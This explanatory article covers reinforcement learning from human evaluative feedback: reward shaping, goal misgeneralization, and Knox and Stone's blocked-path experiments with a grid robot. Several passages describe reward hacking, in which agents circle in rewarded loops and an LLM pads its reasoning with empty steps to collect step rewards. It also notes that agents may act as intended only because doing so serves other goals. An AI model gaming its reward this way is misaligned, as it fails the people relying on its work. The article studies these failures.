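# Whether agents trained by evaluative feedback learn the trainer's goal or only the rewarded behaviour

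## What it means to learn the goal rather than the approved actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a score for them, and changes its behaviour to score better. The score may come from a person pressing a button, a formula a programmer wrote, or another program. It is called evaluative feedback because it rates a behaviour without showing or stating the right one. Engineers have trained robots, game-playing programs and language models this way.

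People who give evaluative feedback usually want something that their scores capture only in part. Suppose a trainer wants her robot to reach its charging point, and she presses "good" when it turns left. After enough presses, the robot turns left. It may have learned to reach the charging point, to turn left, or to do whatever makes her press the button. As long as nothing changes, she cannot tell which, and it usually doesn't matter. The difference appears in the robot's behaviour when it meets a situation she never trained it for.

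### Three robots and a shut door

A map with five places is enough to show this. A short route, S-A-G, and a longer one, S-B-C-G, lead from the start, S, to the goal, G. All the passages are one-way. A trainer watches a robot wander and approves each time it takes a step of the short route, and before long it goes S-A-G every time. Then somebody shuts the door between A and G. The robot detects that the door is shut and starts again from S.

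If the agent stored the approved moves, it walks to A as before and pushes at the door. Nothing it learned refers to G, so it has no reason to try the other way.

If it learned the goal, it goes round by B and C, although the trainer never approved a single step of that route.

If it learned to get approval, everything depends on what it expects from the trainer. Expecting praise for reaching G by any road, it takes the long route and looks just like the robot that learned the goal. Expecting praise for stepping to A, it steps to A. (Researchers who find this pattern in language models call it reward-seeking.)

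With the door open, all three robots took exactly the same steps.

### States, rewards and values

The usual formal model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It has these parts:

- **States**, written s: the situations the agent can be in. On the map, the five places.
- **Actions**, written a: what the agent can do in a state.
- **Transitions**, T(s′ | s, a): the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Shutting the door changes T and nothing else.
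- **Reward**, R(s, a, s′): a number for each step.
- **Policy**, π(a | s): the rule that gives the agent's action, or the odds of each action, in every state.

Rewards arrive one after another, and the agent needs a way to add them up. The sum is the return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much future reward counts. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters and the agent is fully myopic. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of one received now, and at γ = 1 it counts just as much.

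Two further quantities measure how good a position is. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define them in essentially this way, with E standing for the average over chance:

V^π(s) = E[ return, starting from s and following π ]

Q^π(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′) ]

V is the return the agent can expect from a state if it keeps to its policy. Q is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and keeps to its policy after that. An optimal policy takes, in every state, an action with the highest Q that any policy could achieve there, written Q\*. These best values obey a consistency rule, the Bellman equation:

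Q\*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state.

The robot that goes round has a reward function that favours G and a model of the transitions. When the door shuts, it updates the model and recomputes Q\*, and stepping to B then scores higher than stepping to A. The robot with stored moves has only a policy, so it cannot do this. A robot that had stored its old Q values but had no model would be no better off at first, because those values describe a world with an open door. Learning the goal in this sense requires something like a representation of what is worth reaching and the means to work out a new way there.

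### The trainer's goal and the learning objective

None of these formulas includes the trainer's goal. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) distinguish that goal, by which the trainer ultimately judges the agent, from the learning objective, the quantity the algorithm maximises. The designer chooses the learning objective, including the discount factor. The agent has no access to the trainer's goal. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, also by Knox and Stone, notes that the agent experiences only its own history of states and actions and the rewards it receives. It can therefore maximise its learning objective perfectly and still perform badly by the trainer's standard.

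The discount factor, γ, limits what the rewards can convey. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next reward, so the trainer has to mark the right move in every state, and a reward function learned from her feedback can encode a policy but no more general goal. At γ = 1 it can encode the policy, the goal, or some mixture. A very simple function can then encode the goal, such as one that gives 0 for the step that reaches it and −1 for every other step. Knox and Stone expected an agent with that sort of reward to cope when its best path becomes blocked, and they tested this on a simulated robot.

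Some goals cannot be expressed as a reward function. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) recounts a theorem about a trainer who sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For some ways of sorting them, no standard reward function gives every acceptable policy a higher expected return than every unacceptable one.

Feedback reaches the agent in four main forms:

- A trainer can score single actions as the agent takes them.
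- A designer can write the reward function in advance; in the simplest grid worlds, as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), that means −1 for each time step and 1 for the goal.
- A person can watch two clips of behaviour and pick the better one, a method that Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, list separately from direct scoring.
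- A program can do the grading: Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews learned reward models, feedback from AI systems, and large pretrained models that write the reward code themselves.

### Why watching the training does not settle it

An observer who records every step an agent takes in training, and knows that its policy is optimal, still cannot work out which reward function it is maximising. One trivial reason is that doubling every reward leaves the same behaviour optimal. Abel and Ho compare reward functions to sentences because two of them can differ in form and mean the same thing, since the numbers matter only through the preferences they represent.

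A less obvious source of ambiguity emerged from an engineering problem. Agents learn slowly when reward comes only at the end of a long task, so designers add extra rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. The agent trains on R + F, where R is the original reward and F is the extra reward, but the designers still care only about R.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes how a reward meant to guide an agent to a goal can keep it from getting there. A cyclist has to ride along a row of four stops to a goal beyond the last one. Each step between stops earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed things up, the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so riding forward and back again earns 1, and the cyclist can repeat it for ever. Without discounting, this eventually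 earns more than the single reward of 100 for reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm saw something similar in 1998. They rewarded an agent for cycling towards the goal and did not punish it for cycling away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the repair. Assign each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and let the extra reward be the discounted difference:

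F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward by moving to a higher potential and loses the same amount when it moves back down. If the cyclist's four stops have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns 2, but a step back now loses 4. The loop therefore loses 2 in total, the same as before any extra reward was added.

The proof subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the original problem's Bellman equation, then adds and subtracts γΦ(s′) inside the average. The result is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q\*(s, a). The value of every action available in s falls by the same amount, so the best action is still the best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Φ as credit assigned to each state, with any policy that starts from s ending up with Φ(s) less. Since the designer can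 choose Φ almost freely, any one optimal policy is optimal for infinitely many reward functions.

It is easy to draw the wrong lesson from this. Φ drops out of the comparison whatever the transitions are, so two reward functions that differ only by potential-based shaping agree about the best route with the door open and also with the door shut. A trainer has no reason to worry about which of them her robot has. The ambiguity that should worry her is wider. Ng and colleagues showed that other additions may change the optimal policy unless one assumes something about the particular world. But training does happen in a particular world, and there many other changes leave the best policy alone. Skalse and colleagues characterised the whole set. A reward function R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ in a given world exactly when some function Ψ of the state satisfies

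E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. Ψ acts as the new value function.

On the map, a reward for reaching G with a small penalty per step meets this condition, and so does a reward for each approved step. Both make the same route best while the door is open. When the door is shut, the first reward function makes the detour best, while the second still rewards walking to A.

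Skalse and colleagues also show that, for a broad class of data about behaviour, a reward function learned under one set of transitions is essentially unconstrained wherever the transitions of a new environment differ, provided the reward can depend on the state in which the agent lands. The shaping theorem does not help here because, as Bahrpeyma stresses, it covers reward added to the original. A reward model learned from human judgements often replaces the original reward, and any guarantee then needs its own proof.

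### Changing the world, the cues or the beliefs

Psychologists use a test that is older than the field to find out whether a rat runs through a maze from habit or to get the water at the end. They change something about the water, and in the version Abel and Ho describe, they move it. If the rat stops running to the old place with only minimal training, they count that as evidence that it had a representation of the goal, because a goal, unlike a habit, combines with new knowledge to produce new behaviour.

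Experiments on artificial agents can follow the same logic. The experimenter lists the things the agent could have learned that fit its training record, then changes the situation so that these possibilities predict different actions. The experimenter gives no further feedback, so that the agent cannot learn the new answer during the test.

Changing the world, for example by shutting the door, separates a robot with stored moves from one that learned the goal. Changing a cue can expose a robot that learned to follow the cue. If a lamp hung over G throughout training, a robot that learned to head for the lamp would behave perfectly until someone moved the lamp to C, where the robot would then stop. A third kind of change affects only the robot's beliefs. If we leave the door open and tell the robot that the trainer now approves of the long route, a robot that learned to get approval will go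 by B and C, while the one with stored moves and the one that learned the goal will both still go through A. Shutting the door would not reliably identify the approval-seeking robot, because a trainer who wants it at G will probably approve of the detour.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalises the idea using the example of a mouse in a maze, with cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and a proxy goal is to reach the corner. A maze layout is called non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such layouts never discourages corner-seeking, however long it continues, because corner-seeking earns the maximum score. Including a few layouts with the cheese elsewhere may not help much. Abdel Sadek and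 colleagues prove that if the share of those layouts is no larger than the shortfall from a perfect score that training tolerates, a policy can pass the training and still pursue the corner afterwards.

### What a result can show

If the robot goes round, that counts heavily against stored moves, but it does not single out "reach G" as what the robot learned. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) illustrate the problem with another mouse, which may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. A goal can always be made narrower by adding a condition. The robot may have learned to reach G, or to reach G in at most three moves, and it would take a longer detour to find out which. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure, only an indication of how well a formal model fits a system. The experiment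 is still useful if much of this is right, because a test between two named candidates can show which predicts the robot's behaviour better, even if a third would have done equally well.

A failed test is ambiguous for a different reason. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability. The robot standing at the shut door may have learned the goal but not know that B leads to C. A fair test therefore requires checking beforehand that the robot can find the long route. The paper also raises the opposite worry, that a system with different goals may behave as intended because doing so is useful to it.

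Behaviour that fits a goal also doesn't prove that anything inside the agent represents that goal. People say that a thermostat is "trying" to keep a room warm. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) begin *Goal Encoding in LLMs* with that example, then look inside language models that are writing code from a list of sub-tasks. To count as a goal, an internal state has to exist before the action begins, work in different contexts, and persist throughout the action. In Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, they identified 122 attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They could produce a correct description of the coming sub-task about nine times in ten, using the outputs of these heads three tokens before the relevant code began. When they copied the same outputs from a Python program into an unfinished C++ one, the model carried out the same operation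 there in 96% of cases.

No behavioural test gives evidence of that kind, but it has two weaknesses. Cutting those 122 heads off from the task description did little harm to the model's performance, which fell sharply only when the researchers cut off 250. The sub-tasks were also written in the prompt in plain English. A model that turns a written instruction into an internal state that guides its actions has done something different from an agent that forms such a state from scores alone.

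## A robot trained by button presses, and what it does when its path is blocked

Knox and Stone studied this question with Kermitbot, a simulated robot frog that learned about its task only from a trainer pressing two keys on a keyboard. They recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and asked each one to teach the robot to find water as fast as possible. The robot moved around a grid of 30 cells, one cell up, down, left or right about every 0.8 seconds, and the shortest route to the water took 19 moves.

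The software counted one key as a reward of +1 and the other as a punishment of −1. Trainers could press a key repeatedly to send a stronger signal. Each first steered the robot to the water three times by hand, so they all knew the task, and then had a practice session. Trainers whose robots came in the top half earned 25% more. Knox and Stone did not tell trainers when to press, so a trainer might reward every correct move or save most of her presses for when the robot arrived.

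### From key presses to moves

The software builds on TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. TAMER does three jobs.

TAMER first divides the credit for each press among the robot's recent moves, in shares that add up to one. It does this because people need time to react, and the robot may have moved on by the time a trainer presses a key. In the grid experiments, TAMER assumed that a press referred to something that had happened between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. If the robot had changed from one move to the next halfway through the window, each move got half the credit.

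TAMER then uses regression to fit a reward model, R̂(s, a), which predicts how much reward the trainer would give for action a in state s. Each move provides one training example, consisting of the state, the action and the credit that the action received. Feedback in one cell also slightly shifts the predictions for neighbouring cells.

Finally, TAMER chooses the action with the highest predicted reward in the current state. Its discount factor is therefore 0.

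For their new experiments Knox and Stone kept the first two parts and replaced the third. The new algorithm, VI-TAMER, plans ahead with value iteration, a standard method that applies the Bellman equation to every state over and over:

V(s) ← max over a of [ R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. VI-TAMER swept through all 30 cells about 40 times per move, so the plan reflected a new key press within a few moves. Because the robot's behaviour was always close to optimal for its current reward model, Knox and Stone could attribute bad behaviour to the learning objective rather than to poor planning. They could also set γ to any value without changing the rest of the robot.

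### Why a short-sighted robot can learn only moves

When γ is 0, the reward model can encode only a policy, because the second term of the formula disappears and takes the transitions T with it. On the five-place map from the previous section, a trainer who rewarded only the arrival at G would leave the robot with no preference at S, where the predicted reward is 0 for both the step to A and the step to B. If she instead rewards the right move in every state, the robot reaches G, but shutting the door changes only T, which has no effect on the robot's choice.

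With γ at 0.9, a single reward of 1 for entering G is enough to make the robot take the detour when the door shuts. While the door is open, the step to A is worth 0.9 and the step to B 0.81. When it shuts, A becomes a dead end, so the step to B has the higher value.

A high γ makes this possible but does not guarantee it. As the previous section showed, rewarding each approved step still favours walking to A after the door shuts. Knox and Stone thought that people might well train this way, and their participants' descriptions of their own strategies supported the idea. They therefore could not assume that the button presses contained any information about the goal.

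TAMER assumes that the trainer's feedback on each step already takes future consequences into account. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) points out that it therefore learns a bad policy from a trainer who reports only the immediate reward of each step. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that relying on the trainer's foresight limits what the agent can achieve, although the agent's short-sightedness may also protect against misbehaviour that is rewarded only after several steps.

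Earlier researchers who trained agents with human feedback had nevertheless chosen short horizons. Programmers who write a reward function rarely set the discount factor γ below 0.9, but these researchers mostly used values between 0.7 and 0.9, and TAMER used 0. One team used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% as much as an immediate one. Knox and Stone were the first to point out this pattern, and they proposed an explanation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012).

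### Positive circuits

People who train agents this way tend to give more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone reexamined two earlier experiments, in which 27 people had taught a program to play Tetris and 19 had taught a simulated car to climb a hill. Of these 46 trainers, 45 did so, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris programs could not clear ten lines in a game, but their trainers still gave more reward than punishment.

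Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, found the same tendency in 14 people who judged recordings of a robot trying to pick up a soft toy. Although two of the four clips each person saw for each robot were failures, positive presses outnumbered negative ones by an average of 2.65 to 1 for a robot with a cute face and 1.71 to 1 for one with a plainer face.

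Whatever the reason for it, this generosity does no harm at γ = 0, because adding the same amount to every move in a state leaves the best move where it was. A robot that adds up future rewards may get into trouble. Suppose that some loop of cells earns an average of 0.5 per step because the trainer has been a little too kind there. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. At γ = 0.99, going round it for ever is worth

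0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99² + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50

If the trainer doubles the reward for the correct route to 1 per step, the robot earns that reward for 19 steps, and then the attempt ends. With discounting, those 19 rewards are worth about 17, which is less than the loop is worth, so the robot does better to keep circling. At γ = 0.9, the loop is worth 5 and the route nearly 9, so the robot goes to the water. At γ = 1, the loop's value is infinite, so no reward for arriving can make the route worth more.

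The cyclist in the previous section had the same problem, but there a designer had chosen the extra rewards and could correct them with a formula, which a person pressing keys in real time does not have.

To see how common the problem was, Knox and Stone ran a learning algorithm on each of the 19 reward models that people had produced while teaching the hill-climbing car. The algorithm practised for 4,000 attempts, at discount factors from 0 to 1. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, in which the car failed to reach the top within the 400 steps allowed. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet in all 19 cases the car collected more predicted reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so it did better on its learning objective even though it failed at the trainer's goal.

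Those 19 people had trained a car with γ = 0, and they might have pressed differently for one that looked ahead. The first grid experiment avoided this problem by using the same γ during and after training. Sessions ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. Knox and Stone had 10, 8, 10, 7 and 7 trainers at γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. They plotted the success rates, and the p-values they reported correspond to full success for 10 of 10 trainers at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1.

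They then searched the 42 finished reward models for positive circuits and found at least one in 35 of them (83.3%). Strictness was only partial protection. Half of the trainers who gave more punishment than reward still created a positive circuit, since a trainer can be harsh overall but too generous in one part of the grid.

The trainers also seem to have adapted to their robots. At γ = 0 all ten gave more reward than punishment, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. The bias towards positive reward therefore depends partly on people and partly on the agents they are training.

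### Ways of breaking the loop

One fix is to make every reward negative, so that the robot learns to end each attempt as soon as possible. Knox and Stone rejected this because it encourages the robot to reach any ending, including a fall into a pit. The designer would have to know in advance that all endings are good, and Knox and Stone wanted to leave that judgement to the trainer.

Another is to make sure that loops earn nothing. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out long visual tasks, proves that if the reward for a step depends only on a progress score before and after it, the only rewards that meet this condition are differences in a potential, the form that Ng and colleagues had shown to be safe. Let h(x) be the reward for going from a score of 0 to a score of x. For the loop from 0 to x and back to earn nothing, the return must earn −h(x). The loop from 0 to x to y and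 back to 0 then forces the step from x to y to earn exactly h(y) − h(x). A trainer would therefore have to take back, for each step in the wrong direction, exactly what she had given for the step in the right one. Loops that lose reward would also be harmless, but she would still have to keep track of every loop.

Language models can fail in a similar way when they are rewarded for each step of a written solution. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another, from a second model, for every reasoning step that looked correct. The model learned to write long runs of short steps that contributed nothing, some of them a single word or an emoji, and it solved fewer problems than a model trained on the first reward alone. Gao and colleagues found two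 remedies. One was to subtract a threshold from the step rewards and cap them at zero, so that extra steps never raised the total. The other was to reward only the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a related failure, in which adding up step rewards taught a model to produce steps of "thinking" without solving the problem.

Knox and Stone chose a third solution for their robot, which leaves the trainer's button presses unchanged. In the first grid experiment the task was episodic, meaning that each attempt ended at the water and later rewards did not count towards that attempt. They now made the task continuing. When the robot reached the water, it was put back at the start, and later rewards counted towards the value of reaching the water.

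In the earlier example, the route that gives a reward of 1 per step now does so for ever, which at γ = 0.99 has a value of 100. The loop still has a value of 50, so the robot goes to the water. If a trainer adds a constant c to all her rewards in a continuing task, the value of every policy changes by c / (1 − γ) and their order stays the same. In an episodic task, the same constant adds most to the policies that take longest to finish. Making the task continuing removes only the penalty for finishing, so the robot would still stay in a loop that gave more reward per step than the route to the water.

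This time there were 20 trainers at γ = 0, 21 at 0.7, 20 at 0.9, 23 at 0.99 and 23 at 1. The robot reached the water five times for 14 of the 20 trainers at 0.9 (70%) and 19 of the 23 at 0.99 (83%), and success rates at 0 and 0.7 were similar. At γ = 1 it did so for 12 of 23 (52%). Knox and Stone had expected that group to do worse because the sums at γ = 1 are infinite in a continuing task. As far as they knew, the group at 0.99 was the first to successfully train a far-sighted agent with live human feedback alone.

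### Two tests after training

The robots did about equally well at every γ below 1, so their training performance was no basis for preferring one setting. Knox and Stone therefore took every robot that had reached the water five times within 300 steps and tested it in two new situations to see what it had learned besides a good route.

In the first test, the robot started in each of ten cells off the shortest route and had 100 steps to reach the water. Robots trained at higher discount factors succeeded more often. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 robots reached the water from all ten cells.

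In the second test, the researchers put an obstacle on the shortest route, two cells below the water, and again allowed 100 steps. No trainer had seen a robot run into something there, so the researchers set the predicted reward to 0 for the two moves that used to lead into that cell and left the rest of the reward model unchanged.

| γ | Trainers | Robots that had learned the task | Of those, robots that got round the obstacle |
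|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 23 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 23 | 12 | 1 |

None of the robots trained with a discount factor of 0 or 0.7 got round the obstacle. Knox and Stone conclude that agents with higher discount factors learn about the goal itself, which makes them more robust when the environment changes. They also mention the "tantalizing prospect" that such an agent might find a far better way to do the task than its trainer had in mind.

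### How far the tests support the conclusion

The blocked-route test is better evidence that a robot has learned the trainer's goal. A robot placed off the route can pass the first test without having learned anything about the water. If it assigns high value to the approved steps and can plan, it will return to the route and follow it to the end. Returning to the route doesn't help when the route itself is blocked. This may be why 18 of the 19 robots passed the first test from every cell and only 9 passed the second.

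Knox and Stone point out another weakness in the first test. Robots with different discount factors may have wandered into different parts of the grid during training. If a robot strayed into one of the ten cells and its trainer steered it back, it could have learned the right move for that cell directly from the trainer's feedback. Unequal experience may have affected the second test too, because some robots could have received feedback along the detour.

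Knox and Stone give no significance test for the blocked path. Fisher's exact test, which they use for similar comparisons elsewhere, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for 9 of 19 against 1 of 14, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.99 and 0.9. The size of the effect is much less certain, because 9 successes out of 19 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to about 70%.

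Counting only the robots that learned the task is less of a problem here than it could have been. It could have created a false difference if only the best trainers had remained in the group at γ = 0.99, but that group lost the smallest share of the three in the table, 4 of 23. At γ = 1, nearly half the robots dropped out, and only one of the remaining 12 got round the obstacle. If we count every trainer and treat the robots that never learned the task as failures, the rates of getting round the obstacle are 39% at 0.99, 5% at 0.9 and 4% at 1.

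The failures at low discount factors are weak evidence about what the trainers had communicated. A robot with γ = 0 cannot respond to a change in the transitions, however it was trained. At γ = 0.7, a reward twenty steps away counts for less than a thousandth of its value, and at 0.9 for about an eighth. Those robots may have had reward models that marked the water clearly but been too short-sighted to act on them. Knox and Stone did not plan with the low-γ groups' reward models at γ = 0.99, which would have shown whether the models or the discounting caused the failures.

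Ten of the robots at γ = 0.99 failed to find the way round the obstacle, although they had the right horizon, a nearly perfect planner and a small world whose transitions the experimenters had given them. Knox and Stone do not report where these robots ended up. The approved steps on the near side of the obstacle may have formed a loop with a higher return than the detour. Another possibility is that the robots kept pushing against the obstacle. The test gave this a reward of exactly 0, so it could be the best choice for a robot whose model predicted mostly punishment along the detour. In either case, the robots would have learned more from the trainer's presses about good moves on the old route than about the water. Knox and Stone also do not compare the presses behind the nine successes with those behind the ten failures, although that might show what kind of feedback conveys a goal.

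Even the nine robots that succeeded did not learn to reach the water for its own sake, because VI-TAMER maximises only predicted key presses. It seems that these robots predicted enough reward for arriving at the water, and little enough for the particular steps, that the best plan still led there after the change. The experiment cannot distinguish a robot that learned the goal from one that maximises approval and predicts that it will come at the water.

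### When the robot can plan only nearby

Updating every state is easy with 30 cells but impossible in most practical tasks. Knox and Stone therefore repeated the continuing task with a local planner, which mainly updates states the robot can easily reach. It simulates many 40-step walks from the current cell and updates the values of the states along them. The researchers kept γ at 0.99 throughout. Twenty-two people trained the robot with the original planner, 19 with the local one, and 18 with the local one in an episodic task.

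The advantage of the long horizon shrank with the local planner. The median robot first reached the water after 250 steps, compared with 70 with the original planner, and far fewer robots reached it ten times (p = 0.0001). Making the task continuing also no longer produced a clear improvement.

Knox and Stone suspect that generous trainers are again responsible. All values start at 0 and most feedback is positive, so the states that the algorithm updates most often end up with higher values than those it rarely updates. These are the states near the robot, so it tends to stay where it is. If it stays, it never gets near the water, and the trainer cannot reward it for arriving. Starting every state with a high value would make the robot explore, but a robot that tries everything regardless of feedback would look unresponsive and exhaust its trainer. Knox and Stone recommend short horizons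 for current applications, where local planning is hard to avoid, and long horizons as a subject for research. They did not run the off-path and blocked-path tests on the robots with local planning.

In a further experiment, Knox and Stone added a black pit that was closer to the start than the water was. The original planner in a continuing task again did best, but in the episodic version the local planner beat the original. Knox and Stone think this is because the original planner, which plans better, was more likely to find the positive circuits. When the learning objective is wrong, an agent that pursues it less well can do more of what the trainer wants.

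Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, tried to improve local planning on a grid of the same size, also with a shortest route of 19 moves. Before any key presses, they showed the robot the way once and used that demonstration to build an initial reward model. At γ = 0.9 and 0.99, the robot then learned the best route in three or four attempts, compared with five to eight without the demonstration. One author did all the training, with ten trials for each setting, and between 75% and 82% of the feedback to the robots without a demonstration was negative. The bias towards positive reward may therefore be weaker in an expert who knows the algorithm.

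Li and colleagues stopped once the robot had learned the best route, and did not block that route or start the robot elsewhere. A survey, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), says VI-TAMER copes better when the layout changes, but it cites only Knox and Stone's own evidence. The blocked-path test appears to have no published replication.

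## What people mean when they reward and punish a learner

The far-sighted robots in the previous section treated each key press as reward and planned to collect as much reward as they could. But a trainer who presses "good" may mean "yes, that was the right move", in which case a robot that adds up her presses misinterprets her feedback. What she means also limits what a robot can learn, because even a perfect planner cannot infer a goal from feedback that carries no information about it.

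*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) sets out two hypotheses about what teachers intend. The reinforcement hypothesis is that teachers give rewards for the learner to maximise, while the communication hypothesis is that they use rewards to tell the learner which actions are right. For example, parents who give a toddler stickers for using the toilet may expect her to want more stickers, or to take the sticker as a sign that she did the right thing.

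### A learner for each hypothesis

Each hypothesis describes the kind of learner the teacher has in mind. Under the reinforcement hypothesis, the teacher imagines the usual far-sighted agent, with the feedback as its reward.

For the communication hypothesis, the 2015 paper used a very simple learner, which takes the action with the best feedback in each state. TAMER follows the same rule, and the two hypothetical learners behave identically when γ is 0. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, replaced it with a learner that draws inferences. It gives every policy π\* that the teacher might want a starting probability, called the prior, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

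P(π\* | history) ∝ P(π\*) × Π P(f | s, a, π\*)

The product Π runs over the steps so far, and f is the feedback for a step. Each factor depends on whether the action was right, meaning the one π\* recommends. With feedback between −1 and 1, the learner assumes a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−2f)) if the action was right and 1 / (1 + e^(2f)) if it was wrong. Feedback of 1 therefore multiplies the odds that the action was right by e², or about 7.4, and feedback of 0.5 multiplies them by about 2.7. No feedback leaves them unchanged. Repeated praise for a step makes this learner more confident that the action was right, but gives it no reason to return to the step for more praise.

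### Teaching a virtual dog

Ho and colleagues needed a task that allowed a positive circuit, the kind of loop that had trapped Knox and Stone's robots, because both learners would behave the same way if the task were just to press a lever once. They drew a garden of three by three tiles. A dog starts in the bottom-left corner, and its house is in the top-right corner. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are flowerbeds. The correct route is up, up, right, right.

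Suppose the teacher rewards every correct step and punishes every wrong one. The dog can go up, up and right, then down through two flowerbed tiles, then left to where it started. This loop earns it four rewards, including one for leaving the flowerbed, and two punishments. If rewards and punishments are the same size, a dog that maximises reward will keep repeating it and never enter the house.

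In the first experiment, 39 people recruited through Mechanical Turk judged 24 steps, each taken by a different dog. They used a sliding scale that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Their feedback for the six steps of the loop added up to +1.20 on average. Only one person gave feedback suited to a reward-maximising dog.

The researchers had asked whether these people believed that a dog minds a scolding much more than it enjoys praise, in which case the loop would not have tempted it. Of the 39, 35 thought that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. When Ho and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2019 using such answers, they found that 36 people had created at least one loop that would give the dog a net gain.

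A second worry was that people might see a shock as reinforcement and praise as a message. In a repeat of the experiment, 40 people could use only physical responses (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 could use only verbal ones. In the physical group 36 people created a loop, and in the verbal group 35 did.

A sensible trainer might reward the intermediate steps at first and stop once the dog knew the way. To check this, the researchers had 37 people train a single dog over eight "game days". They fixed the dog's moves in advance so that it improved, walked the route perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the loop on day eight. The loop still earned +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total. With another 41 people and seven perfect days, the average fell to +0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. This result supports the communication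 hypothesis least, since it suggests that patient teachers may eventually stop giving some loops a positive total. However, these people were still rewarding the intermediate steps, and the experiment did not test shorter loops, such as walking back and forth on the path.

### When the dog takes advantage

Three further experiments, with 180 people each, used dogs that learned from their teachers' feedback, which the earlier dogs had not responded to. Four of the six programs controlling the dogs maximised reward, and the other two inferred the teacher's policy. Each teacher trained one dog for ten days, with up to ten steps a day, and expected a bonus that depended on how well the dog later did alone.

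In earlier simulations, all six programs had learned the task from a simulated teacher that punished steps into the flowerbeds or backwards along the path and rewarded only entering the house. The human teachers got all six to keep to the path, but only the two programs that inferred a policy learned reliably to go into the house. The others tended to walk about on the path collecting praise. The results were similar when the dogs never took random exploratory steps, and when the learner was a four-year-old boy on his way to the bathroom.

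Among the four reward-maximising programs, the ones better at finding reward generally did worse at the task. Knox and Stone saw a similar reversal when their better planner found more of the loops.

The teachers also did not cut the rewards for intermediate steps any faster when the dog was exploiting them. In the first of the three experiments, they gave slightly more to the programs that planned with a map of the garden, which were the best equipped to exploit them.

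This is strong evidence that people do not design their feedback for a competent, far-sighted reward-maximiser, but weaker evidence about what they intend. A teacher might intend her treats as incentives but arrange them badly because the loops are hard to foresee. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not cover every possible strategy and that people may use feedback both as an incentive and as a sign of correctness. They also point out that a reward probably works as a sign of correctness because it is pleasant; few people would use a shock to signal approval.

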